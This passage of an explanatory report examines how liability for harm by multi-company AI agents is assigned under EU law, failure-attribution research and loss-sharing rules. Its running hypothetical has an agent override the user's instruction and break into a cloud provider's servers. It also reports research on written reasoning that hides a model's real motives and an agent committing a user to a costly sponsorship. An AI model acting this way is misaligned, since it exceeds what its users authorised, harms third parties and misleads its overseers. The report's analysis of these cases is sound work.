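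Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a narrower purpose, can move responsibility to the company that does it. If Y trained a downloaded model to be more persistent in completing bookings, and this weakened its refusal to break into servers, Y would have created the defect. Under Article 8(2) of the EU directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then markets it counts as its manufacturer. The developer could defend itself by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model. That would be harder if Y had used the developer's own fine-tuning service, because the developer might still have had control over the model.

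If a data supplier sold Y training examples that labelled break-ins as acceptable, the data themselves would be faulty. If the labels were accurate but Y used the data for an unsuitable purpose, the mistake would be Y's. The EU directive may not apply to the supplier in either case, because its preamble does not treat information as a product.

### What does the AI Act require before any harm?

The EU's AI Act gives companies duties that apply whether or not anyone is hurt. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act divides these duties among model providers, system providers and deployers. The model provider corresponds to the model developer, and the system provider to the orchestrator.

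Providers of general-purpose models must give technical documentation to companies that build on them. If a model poses "systemic risk", as mainly the most capable models do, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Most duties of system providers and deployers apply only to "high-risk" systems, which are systems for sensitive purposes that the act lists, such as access to education, and safety components of certain regulated products. The duties of these systems' providers include risk management, logging and design for human oversight. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system.

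Booking a class is not a high-risk use, so Y and the booking firm would have few duties under the act. The model's developer would have more. This is almost the reverse of their positions under data protection law.

A company further down the chain can become the provider of a high-risk system. Under Article 25 of the act as adopted in 2024, this happens if it does one of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
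- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

If the booking firm started using Y's agent to rank job applicants, the firm would become the provider of a high-risk system, because recruitment is on the list. Y would no longer be that system's provider, but it would have to give the firm information and technical help unless Y had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

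A company that modifies a model can also become a model provider. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies its tools, services or components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. In the recruitment example, the maker of the browser tool would need such an agreement with the booking firm, although it may have dealt only with Y until then. People who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence do not need an agreement, except for general-purpose models. A separate exception relieves open-source model providers of some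 documentation duties, unless their models pose systemic risk.

Many of these duties are not yet in force. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the act and new transparency rules on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Council approved in June 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The written agreements are part of the high-risk rules, so companies will not need them before those dates.

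A breach of the AI Act does not by itself entitle Maria or Z to compensation. Authorities can fine the company, but the victims receive none of the money. Kokalari's answer in Parliament therefore does not address who pays the victims. A breach can still help a claimant under another law. For example, if a system lacked the logging that a safety rule required, a court could presume under the Product Liability Directive that the system was defective. The same failure might also be evidence of carelessness in a negligence claim.

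### Risks that appear only in combination

Duties to prevent harm rest on the assumption that someone can foresee it. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) doubt that any one company in an AI supply chain can. Developers know their models' limitations but not how others will use the models, while users know the task but may not know those limitations. Some risks come from how several companies' technologies interact, so they may not appear until someone uses the finished system.

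A tool that reads private documents may be safe on its own, and so may a tool that posts to websites, but an agent that has both can publish the documents. The model developer could not list every such pair in advance, so requiring it to disclose all known risks would not help. Gardhouse and colleagues likewise conclude that disclosure duties do not adequately address responsibility divided among many companies.

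Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible to its regulator, but would also consider what each supplier contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. That is sensible for regulation, because an authority can give different companies different duties. It would be a poor rule for compensating Maria, who would have to investigate every company involved before she knew whom to sue. Under the Product Liability Directive, she can start with Y. If Y gave the agent both tools, Y chose the combination, and Article 7 requires the court to consider the foreseeable effects of products that people will use together.

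The directive is less helpful to Maria if the agent found the second tool by itself. Under the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. So Y would probably not answer for a defect in a server that its agent discovered while running, although data protection law might well make Y a joint controller for sending data there. Maria would have to sue the server's owner or show that an agent free to connect to anything was defective. She would have a reasonable case that it was, since Y could have limited the agent to tools Y had tested.

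The argument from unforeseeable combinations also applies only to risks that depend on a combination, so it does not protect a model developer from answering for its model's tendency to break into servers.

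## Can anyone show which component caused the harm?

A model's tendency to break into servers makes its developer liable only if someone can show that the tendency caused the loss. It helps to separate three questions: what happened, which component's failure was necessary for the harm, and which party was at fault. PocketOS and Railway, for example, agree on nearly every step of the database deletion but still dispute who was to blame.

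Courts usually decide whether a failure was necessary by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. Suppose that, in the booking-firm variant, the firm's settings let the agent open any web address, although it needed only the class's website and the link to Alice's document.

| Failure | Company | What would have happened without it | Does the agent's log show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
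| Weak safeguard in the model | Model developer | The model would have refused to break in | Yes, as a decision to break in |
| No approval step | Company Y | The software would have waited for Alice | Only as something missing |
| Excessive permissions | Booking firm | The agent could not have reached the rest of Z's servers | Only if the log includes the settings |

Each failure was necessary for the break-in, so it had at least three causes. Z's maintenance was also necessary, but Z's service agreement allowed it, so a necessary cause isn't always someone's fault.

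The test can also miss a cause. If the agent had a second, equally unrestricted tool, each tool's supplier could say that restricting its own would have changed nothing. Courts make exceptions for such cases because otherwise each supplier could avoid liability by pointing to the other's failure.

### How well can software locate a failure?

Engineers also need to find out which part of an agent failed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents with different jobs, such as searching the web or writing code, work on one task. Three experts read the logs and named the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. This took them 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers.

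The researchers then asked language models to do the same. The models found the agent most often, 53.5 per cent of the time, when given the whole log at once. They found the step most often when given the log one step at a time, but still only 14.2 per cent of the time.

Newer methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces how an error spread. On the same 184 runs, its method identified the right agent in 72.3 per cent of cases and the exact step in 52.7 per cent. Long runs remain difficult. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports finding the exact step in 50.0 per cent of the shorter, automatically generated runs but only 32.8 per cent of runs from a hand-built system, some of which exceed 100 steps.

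Scores are higher on a newer test, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers produced its 12,326 failed runs by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if it failed, so they know the cause of each failure. On 300 of these runs, Deng and colleagues found the exact step 80.3 per cent of the time.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) presents a method that checks whether an agent misread correct information or faithfully passed on something that was already wrong, a distinction that would also matter to a court. In one run, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces that lie farthest apart, but the next agent misused that result and reported Honolulu and Quincy. Across 1,228 runs from both tests, the method found the exact step at fault 57.6 per cent of the time on average.

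Real accidents are often more complicated than runs with one inserted error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), an AI model studied 95 failed runs and recorded a second, independent fault in 34 of them. Faults also combine. *VERSE* (2026) inserted two faults into successful runs, and 81.0 per cent of the runs failed, more than with either fault alone. Even with a single inserted fault, the paper's system identified the exact step only 36.9 per cent of the time.

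### Why a faulty step does not settle fault

These tests measure how often a method agrees with a label, and the label depends on a convention. Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, which is close to the courts' test of necessity. If several errors qualify, they choose the earliest. That is sensible for debugging, but the law has no general rule that the earliest necessary failure is the legal cause.

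Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, attribute a failure to a later component, rather than to the earliest error, if that component had the job of catching the error and missed it. In the midnight booking, the earliest error was probably the model's decision to break in, but Chen and colleagues would attribute the failure to Y's software if Y had given it the job of stopping high-impact steps. Neither convention tests whether the developer or Y took reasonable care.

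Experts disagree about what caused a failure even when no legal question is involved. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently annotated 289 runs differed over which step caused the failure in up to about 60 per cent of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, for example, while another would accept starting with code. Liao and colleagues resolve close cases with preset principles about responsibility, such as how to choose between the agent that wrote a bad plan and the one that carried it out. A court that relied on such a tool would also rely on its designers' view of who ought to answer for the failure.

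Naming the agent that failed does not identify the company responsible. In most of the Who&When systems, every agent ran on the same OpenAI model, so blaming the web-searching agent does not show whether the model, the orchestrator's instructions or the browser tool was at fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an agent is sometimes the wrong unit to blame.

In the Who&When data, Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 58 runs from the hand-built system crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The experts who labelled the data blamed an agent other than the coordinating one in 21 of those 25 runs. The blamed agents may have made real mistakes, but the labels leave out what the filter and the surrounding software did. The researchers found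 the crashes by searching the logs directly, so this finding does not depend on the AI model's judgement.

Rerunning the task with one component changed would be better evidence. An expert could recreate the midnight booking, switch on an approval step and see whether the agent still broke in. Chen and colleagues let a method rerun parts of a task, which raised its accuracy in naming the step from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent. But *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) points out that people who label past failures cannot regenerate what would have followed a correct action. A model may also behave differently each time, so the expert would need many reruns and could offer only a probability. The reruns would be impossible if the developer had withdrawn that version of the model.

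### Who holds the record?

Each company sees a different part of the task. The table shows what each could normally have recorded in the booking-firm variant.

| Party | What it could have recorded | What it would not see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests to the model, its replies and its exact version | Whether Y's software carried out a reply |
| Tool provider | Clicks, keystrokes and the pages that came back | Alice's instructions and the purpose of the clicks |
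| Company Y | Standing instructions, approval rules and the order of events | How the developer trained and tested the model |
| Booking firm | Its settings and its reasons for choosing them | Most individual actions |
| Cloud provider Z | Connections to its servers and changes to its files | Who or what was behind the connections |

Y has the fullest record, but Z has only its own when it starts its claim, which makes the failure harder to locate. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system from their logs, accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell from 66 to 54 per cent, and accuracy in identifying the faulty step fell from 30 to 17 per cent. They estimate that in at least 21 per cent of the Who&When cases, nobody could reliably locate the failure from the agents' outputs alone.

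*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates the question of which agent caused an outcome from that of who authorised its action. It describes both questions as manageable when one organisation governs the whole system, but most agents built from several companies' parts are not governed this way. Both questions become harder to answer when one company's agent passes work to another's. Srinivasan notes on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that companies often keep no log of these handoffs, and that a deployer may not know which other agents worked on its behalf.

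Srinivasan proposes that the law require a record of every handoff, including which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, because even a perfect log is of little use if nobody can connect the agent to a company. The records that Chen and colleagues collected also include the full input at each step, every tool call with its result, and the system's configuration and code. To answer the legal questions, a shared record would also need to show the permissions in force, who set them, and which approvals the software requested or skipped. The OpenTelemetry project already has a common format for logging agents' actions, but Srinivasan points out that no law requires companies to use such tools.

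A complete record would create its own risks. For the midnight booking, it would contain Alice's card details and perhaps the strangers' documents. Jenkins and colleagues suggest layering records, disclosing only the relevant parts, and storing routine data and evidence for different periods. Each company could keep its own part, protected against later alteration, and release to a court only what the dispute requires.

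Companies also need a reason to keep records that might be used against them. An expert group set up by the European Commission proposed one in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019). Producers would have to build in logging where proportionate. If the log was missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to it, a court would presume whatever the log should have helped to prove, unless the defendant showed otherwise.

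### What is the agent's written reasoning worth?

In the midnight booking, the model wrote that it went ahead because Alice was asleep and the class might fill up. IMDA warns that a model generates such explanations the same way as its other output, so they are not a direct record of how the model reached its decision.

Experiments support the warning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers put hints in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. However, METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) found that when a hint was too complicated to use without written reasoning, the reasoning almost always revealed it. The AI model reported a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions in 43 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues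 studied.

Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of a complicated plan than of a motive. Breaking into a server takes many steps, and the model probably had to work out some of them in writing. It did not need to write down why it ignored Alice's instruction, so the remark about her being asleep may not be the real reason.

For a claim against Y, the model's real reason for acting matters less, because a hard stop at the model's high-impact label would have worked whatever the reason. The log is much weaker evidence against the model developer, because it does not show which part of the training produced the behaviour. It is also not unusual for an agent to note a problem and carry on. Wang and colleagues report 19 runs in which an agent acknowledged evidence against what it was doing and continued unchanged.

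### What if nobody can prove the cause?

Suppose that on another night the agent deletes some of Z's files, which costs Z $100,000. Either the model chose the wrong button or the browser tool clicked in the wrong place, and the logs needed to tell which happened are gone. If the two explanations are equally likely, Z cannot prove that either was more likely than not, so under the ordinary rule Z loses against both suppliers.

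Courts have sometimes relaxed this rule. In *Summers v Tice*, a 1948 California case, two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show which hunter had fired it, so the court required each to prove that he had not. But both hunters had been careless, whereas only one of the agent's components may have been faulty. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive helps some claimants with presumptions, but not a company like Z.

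The Commission's expert group proposed a broader answer, which it called the "commercial and technological unit". All the suppliers in such a unit would be jointly and severally liable under these conditions:

- They cooperate, under a contract or something similar, to provide different elements of the unit.
- The victim proves that at least one element caused the damage in a way that gives rise to liability.
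- The victim cannot prove which element it was.

To decide whether products form a unit, a court would consider whether the suppliers market them together, how much the products depend on each other technically, and how specific or exclusive the combination is. The group's example was a burglar alarm that fails to alert the police. One company made the alarm, another made the smart-home system it was connected to, a third installed that system, and a fourth provided the platform it ran on. The owner should not be worse off than if one company had supplied everything.

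The EU has not enacted this rule, and the rule would not make suppliers strictly liable. In a negligence claim, Z would still have to prove that someone had been careless, so the rule would not help Z if everyone had taken reasonable care.

Y and the booking firm would probably form a unit, because they have a contract and offer the agent to customers together. The model developer is a harder case, because Y's agent cannot work without a model, but the developer sells the same model to many companies and Y might be able to switch to another. The maker of the browser tool is in a similar position. A server that the agent found by itself would fall outside the unit, because its owner had not agreed to cooperate with anyone.

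Under the proposal, as under joint control, the victim can claim against any member of a group and leave the members to divide the loss. Technical dependence between products also resembles the inseparable contributions that data protection authorities look for. But joint controllers need no contract, and each must influence the processing for its own purposes. A member of a unit needs no such influence, so a tool maker that is only a processor under the GDPR could belong to the unit.

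The main objection is that the rule can make innocent suppliers pay. If the browser tool had worked perfectly but its maker could not prove this, Z could collect the whole $100,000 from the maker. The maker might then recover little from the others, because nobody could prove their fault either. As with joint control, this risk might favour companies that make every component themselves.

As with the hotel and the travel agency, the objection is weaker for companies that chose each other as partners and could have agreed on insurance and logs in advance than for a small tool maker that accepted Y's standard terms. A fair version of the rule would release any supplier that could show from its records that its own component had worked correctly. This would protect careful suppliers and give all of them a reason to keep good logs.

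IMDA's working group discussed a simpler arrangement, in which the law would name the roles that share strict liability, such as model developer, orchestrator and deployer. One of those companies might have to pay the victim first. Z would not have to show that the companies had cooperated or that any had been careless, but careful companies would be liable along with careless ones. Srinivasan suggests, as one option, presuming the developer of the coordinating agent primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise. That would give Z an obvious company to sue and put the burden of proof on the company that usually has the fullest record.

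## How could the loss be divided among the parties?

Even if the logs survive and everyone agrees on what the agent did to Z, the companies still have to divide the loss, and each company's share depends heavily on the rule they use.

Suppose that in the booking-firm variant, the agent breaks into Z's servers and Z loses €100,000 (all figures here are invented). The model did not refuse to break in, and Company Y's software had no approval step to stop it. Together these two failures caused €40,000 of the loss, and neither would have caused any loss alone. The booking firm had also given the agent far wider permissions than it needed, which let it go on to other servers and cause the other €60,000. The permissions would have been harmless if either the model or Y's software had stopped the break-in. The browser tool worked correctly and made no difference to the loss.

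| Rule | Model developer | Company Y | Booking firm | Tool maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | €25,000 | €25,000 | €25,000 | €25,000 |
| Fault, if a court assesses it at 30, 50 and 20 per cent | €30,000 | €50,000 | €20,000 | €0 |
| Cheapest prevention, if that was Y's approval step | €0 | €100,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Causal contribution | €40,000 | €40,000 | €20,000 | €0 |

Under a fifth rule, one party pays Z in full and then recovers from the rest. The final shares depend on which of the other four rules applies among the companies.

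### Equal shares

Equal shares are easy to calculate, because a court only has to count the parties. French law uses them as a last resort, according to Bruno Deffains's preface to a 2022 reissue of Ferey and Dehez (2016), *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*. Parties at fault contribute according to the seriousness of their fault and their causal role. If no party was at fault, only causal role counts, and if the court cannot assess causal role, the parties pay equal shares.

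The obvious problem with equal shares is that the tool maker pays €25,000 even though its tool worked. A court could leave out the tool maker because it is not liable, but each company's share would still depend too much on the number of companies. With three liable parties, the developer and Y would together pay two-thirds of the loss. If they merged, they would pay half, even though the break-in was the same. Equal shares therefore favour companies that make several components themselves, and they do not reduce the share of a company that was more careful than the others.

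### Shares by fault

From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law passed in 2026 will divide liability between AI developers and deployers according to their "relative fault". It covers discrimination claims about important decisions, such as hiring, that automated technology materially influenced. A developer will be liable only to the extent that the deployer used the technology in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. The law creates no new joint and several liability but preserves any that already exists.

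This rule rewards care, since a company that did nothing wrong pays nothing. However, there is no formula for judging fault, and the people who judge it may blame the AI. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in invented accidents involving generative AI. Each participant judged two of four cases, dividing the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. About a third assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case.

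The researchers then explained to the participants that an AI system is not a legal person, and asked them to divide the fault again without it. In 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user rather than to the company. The figure was 27 per cent on a stricter measure that allows for the share each party already had.

The gap between these figures makes the size of the effect uncertain, and the participants read short descriptions instead of hearing evidence. The study also treated the developer and the deployer as one company, so it doesn't show how jurors would divide fault between Y and the model developer. It still suggests that Alice could bear part of the blame for a decision the model made against her instructions.

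### Shares by control or cheapest prevention

A court could instead look at who could have prevented the harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an AI system built on another company's model as a stack of layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of its conduct. Whoever controls a layer would be liable for a failure in it. Recording Y as the agent's owner would not by itself make Y responsible for a model Y cannot change.

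The economic version of this rule places liability on the party that can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes it from the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law, but adds that if several parties can each reduce the harm, a party that faces no liability will probably spend too little on doing so. Making Y pay the whole €100,000 would give Y a strong reason to add an approval step but give the developer no reason to correct the model.

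It can also be hard to say whose precaution is cheapest. Suppose Y could add an approval step for €5,000 and the developer could correct the model for €2 million. Y's precaution is much cheaper if the court considers only this accident. But if a thousand orchestrators use the model, their approval steps would cost €5 million altogether, and the developer could protect all their customers for less than half of that.

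Control can also change during a task. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He said he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao would use the record of the interaction to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised, and decide liability from that point. In the midnight booking, that point was the break-in, which favours Alice. This method does not help divide the loss between Y and the developer, because each controlled a layer that failed at the same moment.

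The loss is easier to divide when one company has changed another's component. According to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), if a company further down the chain removed a model's safety guardrails, the model's developer should be less liable and that company or its users more liable.

### Shares by causal contribution

*How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) divides a loss using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the result of a joint effort. The calculation introduces the parties' failures one at a time and charges each party for the loss that its failure adds. Since the order is arbitrary, each party's share, its Shapley value, is the average of its charges over every possible order.

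Leaving out the tool maker for the moment, three parties can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Developer adds | Y adds | Booking firm adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, Y, firm | €0 | €40,000 | €60,000 |
| Developer, firm, Y | €0 | €100,000 | €0 |
| Y, developer, firm | €40,000 | €0 | €60,000 |
| Y, firm, developer | €100,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Firm, developer, Y | €0 | €100,000 | €0 |
| Firm, Y, developer | €100,000 | €0 | €0 |
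| Average | €40,000 | €40,000 | €20,000 |

In the first row, the developer's failure adds nothing because Y's software would still stop the break-in. Y's failure then adds €40,000 and the firm's permissions add €60,000. In the second row, the permissions are already in place when Y fails, so Y's failure adds the whole €100,000. Including the tool maker raises the number of orders to 24, but the tool maker adds nothing in any of them, so it pays nothing and the other averages stay the same.

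Splitting each part of the loss equally among the parties whose failures it required gives the same result more quickly. The €40,000 required two failures, so the developer and Y each pay €20,000 of it. The €60,000 required three, so the developer, Y and the firm each pay €20,000 of it.

The method has attractive properties. In *Responsibility for Cartel Damages* (2022), Napel and Welter apply it to companies that fixed prices together and point out that two firms with identical effects on the harm pay the same amount. Ferey and Dehez add that, when harms follow one another, a party's payment does not depend on damage others did before it. If the first part of Z's loss had been €400,000 instead of €40,000, the booking firm would still pay €20,000. With a fixed 20 per cent share for fault, it would pay €92,000, mostly for damage that its permissions did not affect.

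Other divisions besides the Shapley value are also consistent with causation. Ferey and Dehez call a division "unobjectionable" if no party or group pays less than the damage it would have caused without the others, or more than the damage it added. In the example, the tool maker must pay nothing, the firm can pay at most €60,000, and the developer and Y must together pay at least €40,000. An equal split among all four fails this test because the tool maker would have to pay. An equal split among the other three passes, as does making Y pay everything. The court therefore has a wide choice in how to divide the loss among those three.

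A court can use fault to make that choice. Ferey and Dehez find this method in *Webb v Barclays Bank*, an English case from 2001. Mrs Webb tripped on the bank's badly maintained forecourt while working there, and a hospital then negligently advised her to have her leg amputated. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and sought a contribution from the hospital trust. The court made the bank bear the £53,945 attributed to the fall alone. It divided the remaining £112,008, for the amputation, 25 per cent to the bank and 75 per cent to the trust, so the bank bore £81,947 in total and the trust £84,006.

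The same two steps work for the break-in. Suppose a court again assesses the fault of Y, the developer and the firm at 50, 30 and 20 per cent. It divides the first €40,000 between Y and the developer in the ratio 50 to 30, and the remaining €60,000 among all three. Y pays €55,000, the developer €33,000 and the firm €12,000. The firm pays €8,000 less than if the court had applied the percentages to the whole loss, because it pays nothing towards the damage that would have happened without its permissions.

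The main difficulty for a court is determining the loss that each possible group of failures would have caused. Four parties form 15 groups and ten form 1,023, and nobody observed any of these alternative accidents. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a table of each party's responsibility for each harm, and relies on detailed records to give its entries a causal basis. Without such records, precise shares would imply more certainty than the evidence supports.

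The result also depends on what counts as taking part in the accident. The tool maker pays nothing because the court compares its working tool with a faultless one. If the court instead compared the agent with one that had no browser tool, it would find that the break-in could not have happened without the tool, making the tool as necessary as the model. The tool maker, the developer and Y would then pay €28,333 each and the firm €15,000. The calculation is the same in both cases, so the choice between zero and €28,333 is a legal one. Under a rule based on failures, the tool maker should pay nothing, because supplying something useful is not in itself a failure.

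### One party pays first

In Mrs Webb's case, the bank paid her in full and then argued with the hospital trust over how much of the loss each should bear. Article 82 of the GDPR gives a controller that pays the whole loss a similar right to recover from the others. This benefits the victim, who does not have to wait for that argument to end.

An insurer or a pooled fund, rather than a supplier, could pay the victim first. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a system in which every agent must carry liability insurance. The insurer compensates the victim and then recovers the money from whoever was liable. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* considers pooled funds, using the American fund for vaccine injuries as a model. About 60 per cent of that fund's awards are paid through settlements, in which the government does not find that a vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could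 pay Z even if nobody could identify the component at fault.

Even if one party pays first, the companies still need a rule for their final shares. The first payer bears the cost of any dispute over those shares and the risk that another party can't pay. If an insurer or fund pays and recovers nothing, careless suppliers may bear none of the cost unless their premiums or contributions later rise.

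### When the orchestrator cannot pay

Now suppose that Y is insolvent and pays nothing. The shares by causal contribution are still €40,000, €40,000 and €20,000, so €40,000 is missing.

| Rule | Z's loss | Developer's loss | Booking firm's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | €40,000 | €40,000 | €20,000 |
| Joint and several, Z collects from the developer | €0 | €80,000 | €20,000 |
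| Joint and several, Z collects from the firm | €0 | €40,000 | €60,000 |
| Joint and several, the others share Y's part | €0 | €66,667 | €33,333 |

As with the hotel and the travel agency, the victim bears the shortfall under proportionate liability, and the solvent companies bear it under joint and several liability. Under joint and several liability, the booking firm's loss here can triple just because Z chose to collect from it. The rule in the last row avoids this by dividing Y's unpaid part between the other two in proportion to their own shares. German law also makes the remaining debtors share such a shortfall. Sharing the shortfall is fairer than letting Z's choice decide who bears it, though the developer and the firm still pay more than they would if Y were solvent.

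Nguyen and colleagues tested the objection that jurors who know about joint and several liability might invent some fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. They explained liability rules to some participants and showed them what each division of fault would mean in money. These participants moved a party's fault across the threshold at which the legal result changed in only 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not learned of such a threshold. One participant raised the company's fault from 10 per cent to exactly 51 per cent, which made it liable for the full compensation, and justified this with an assumption that was not in the case.

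Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. Nevada and Oregon generally use proportionate liability, but both already make exceptions of this kind for some environmental harm. The proposal would protect victims when jurors shift blame from the AI to a user who has no money, but not when they shift it to the victim.

### Does the division make anyone more careful?

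A company that bears only part of a loss may spend too little on preventing it. Suppose that the parties are strictly liable for their Shapley shares of the loss, and that Y could prevent an otherwise certain accident by building an approval step for €50,000. The step would prevent a €100,000 loss, but Y would save only its €40,000 share, so it would not build the step.

Making each party pay for everything its failure added would solve this problem. But the developer would then pay €100,000, Y €100,000 and the firm €60,000, a total of €260,000 for a loss of €100,000. Ferey and Dehez acknowledge this conflict between incentives and fairness, and suggest choosing whichever unobjectionable division gives the best incentives. For example, a court could make Y pay €70,000, the developer €20,000 and the firm €10,000. Y would then find the approval step worth building, though the others would have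 less reason to take precautions.

Making a company pay a small share of the total loss is sometimes enough to give it a reason to keep that loss low. Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation*, model a supply chain in which a shock forces one company to cancel a delivery. Its customer must then cancel one of its own deliveries, and so on down the chain. If each company pays only for its customer's direct loss, the first may choose a cancellation that costs its customer little but sets off a long and expensive series. If each pays a fixed share of the total loss, even if the shares are equal, they all prefer the series of cancellations with the lowest total loss.

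Those companies choose between cancellations and do not have to buy precautions. An orchestrator is in a similar position when it chooses between two default settings that cost the same, because any share of the whole loss gives it a reason to pick the safer one. For costly precautions, such as months of testing, the size of the share matters much more.

Companies can also undo the law's division of the loss by bargaining with each other. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a supply chain in which one provider supplies an AI model to several businesses. The provider decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses choose how much to spend on safety themselves and compete for customers. Tsoy first assumes that only the businesses pay for accidents. The provider still has some reason to invest in safety because it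 can charge more for a safer model.

The model provider may invest too little in safety, because its fees do not capture all the benefit that a safer model brings to the businesses using it. Competition, however, generally leads those businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. In the economic model, moving part of the existing liability to the provider does not change anyone's safety spending or profits, because the provider passes the cost on through higher fees. Adding new liability can raise safety spending, but it also makes AI less profitable, which reduces what the companies are willing to invest. The overall effect depends on how far safety work can reduce the cost of accidents.

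This is a useful warning against expecting too much from changing the percentages. But Tsoy models everyday errors, not catastrophes, and assumes that the businesses are alike and can negotiate their fees, which a small orchestrator that accepts standard terms can't do much. The result also covers only what the companies spend and earn, not whether a victim like Z gets paid.

Insolvency also weakens incentives. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) explains that a firm will disregard any liability beyond its assets. Many providers of AI legal services, the paper's subject, are young companies with limited funds. If Y owns only €30,000, a claim for €100,000 threatens it no more than a claim for €30,000. Making Y solely liable would then neither compensate Z nor persuade Y to build the approval step. Joint and several liability gives the developer and the booking firm a reason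 to check that Y has money or insurance before dealing with it.

A rich supplier that has to pay for everyone may become too cautious. Suppose the developer earns €1,000 from supplying Y, and the agent brings users benefits worth €20,000. If the developer expects to pay €3,000 on average for accidents that Y should have prevented, it will refuse to supply Y, and users will lose a worthwhile service. In Tsoy's model, the developer would raise its fee instead. In practice, it may find it simpler to turn away small customers than to investigate each one and set an individual price.

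### Strict liability with limits

IMDA's working group discussed shared strict liability, under which the companies named by law would divide the loss according to their relative responsibility, including how much control each had. Since the technical evidence could make dividing the loss slow, one of them might pay Z first, either because it has the money or is closest to the harm. The group expected it would be complicated to choose this company and to decide which companies to name.

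These two criteria can point to different companies. Y is closest to the break-in, but the developer is probably richer. If the aim is to pay Z quickly, choosing Y makes little sense unless it is required to hold insurance or other funds.

Supporters thought shared strict liability would compensate victims effectively, make users more confident, and encourage suppliers to limit what their agents do and build better safeguards. Others objected that harm from an agent can spread widely and unpredictably, whereas strict liability has traditionally covered risks with a fairly clear scope. Companies might stay out of a market if they could not estimate their liability.

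Some members also feared that users would become careless if somebody else always paid. Others answered the objection that careful companies would be liable too. They argued that even a responsible company chose to release an agent it knew to be unpredictable. That is a good reason to make the company compensate Z, but it does not justify ignoring care when the companies divide the loss among themselves. A contribution rule based on fault could still reward the careful ones.

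The group discussed several ways to limit strict liability. They would affect Z very differently:

- A cap on the amount would let companies estimate their risk. With a cap of €50,000 for the whole accident, Z would bear the other half of its loss.
- A limit by distance would cover only harm within one or two "hops". IMDA does not explain how to count them. If the count starts at the agent, Z is one hop away and the strangers whose documents it exposed are two.
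- A limit to high-risk uses would probably exclude the whole accident, because booking a class is not an obviously risky task.
- A limit to business-to-consumer cases would leave Z's position unclear, because Y serves consumers but Z is a business.

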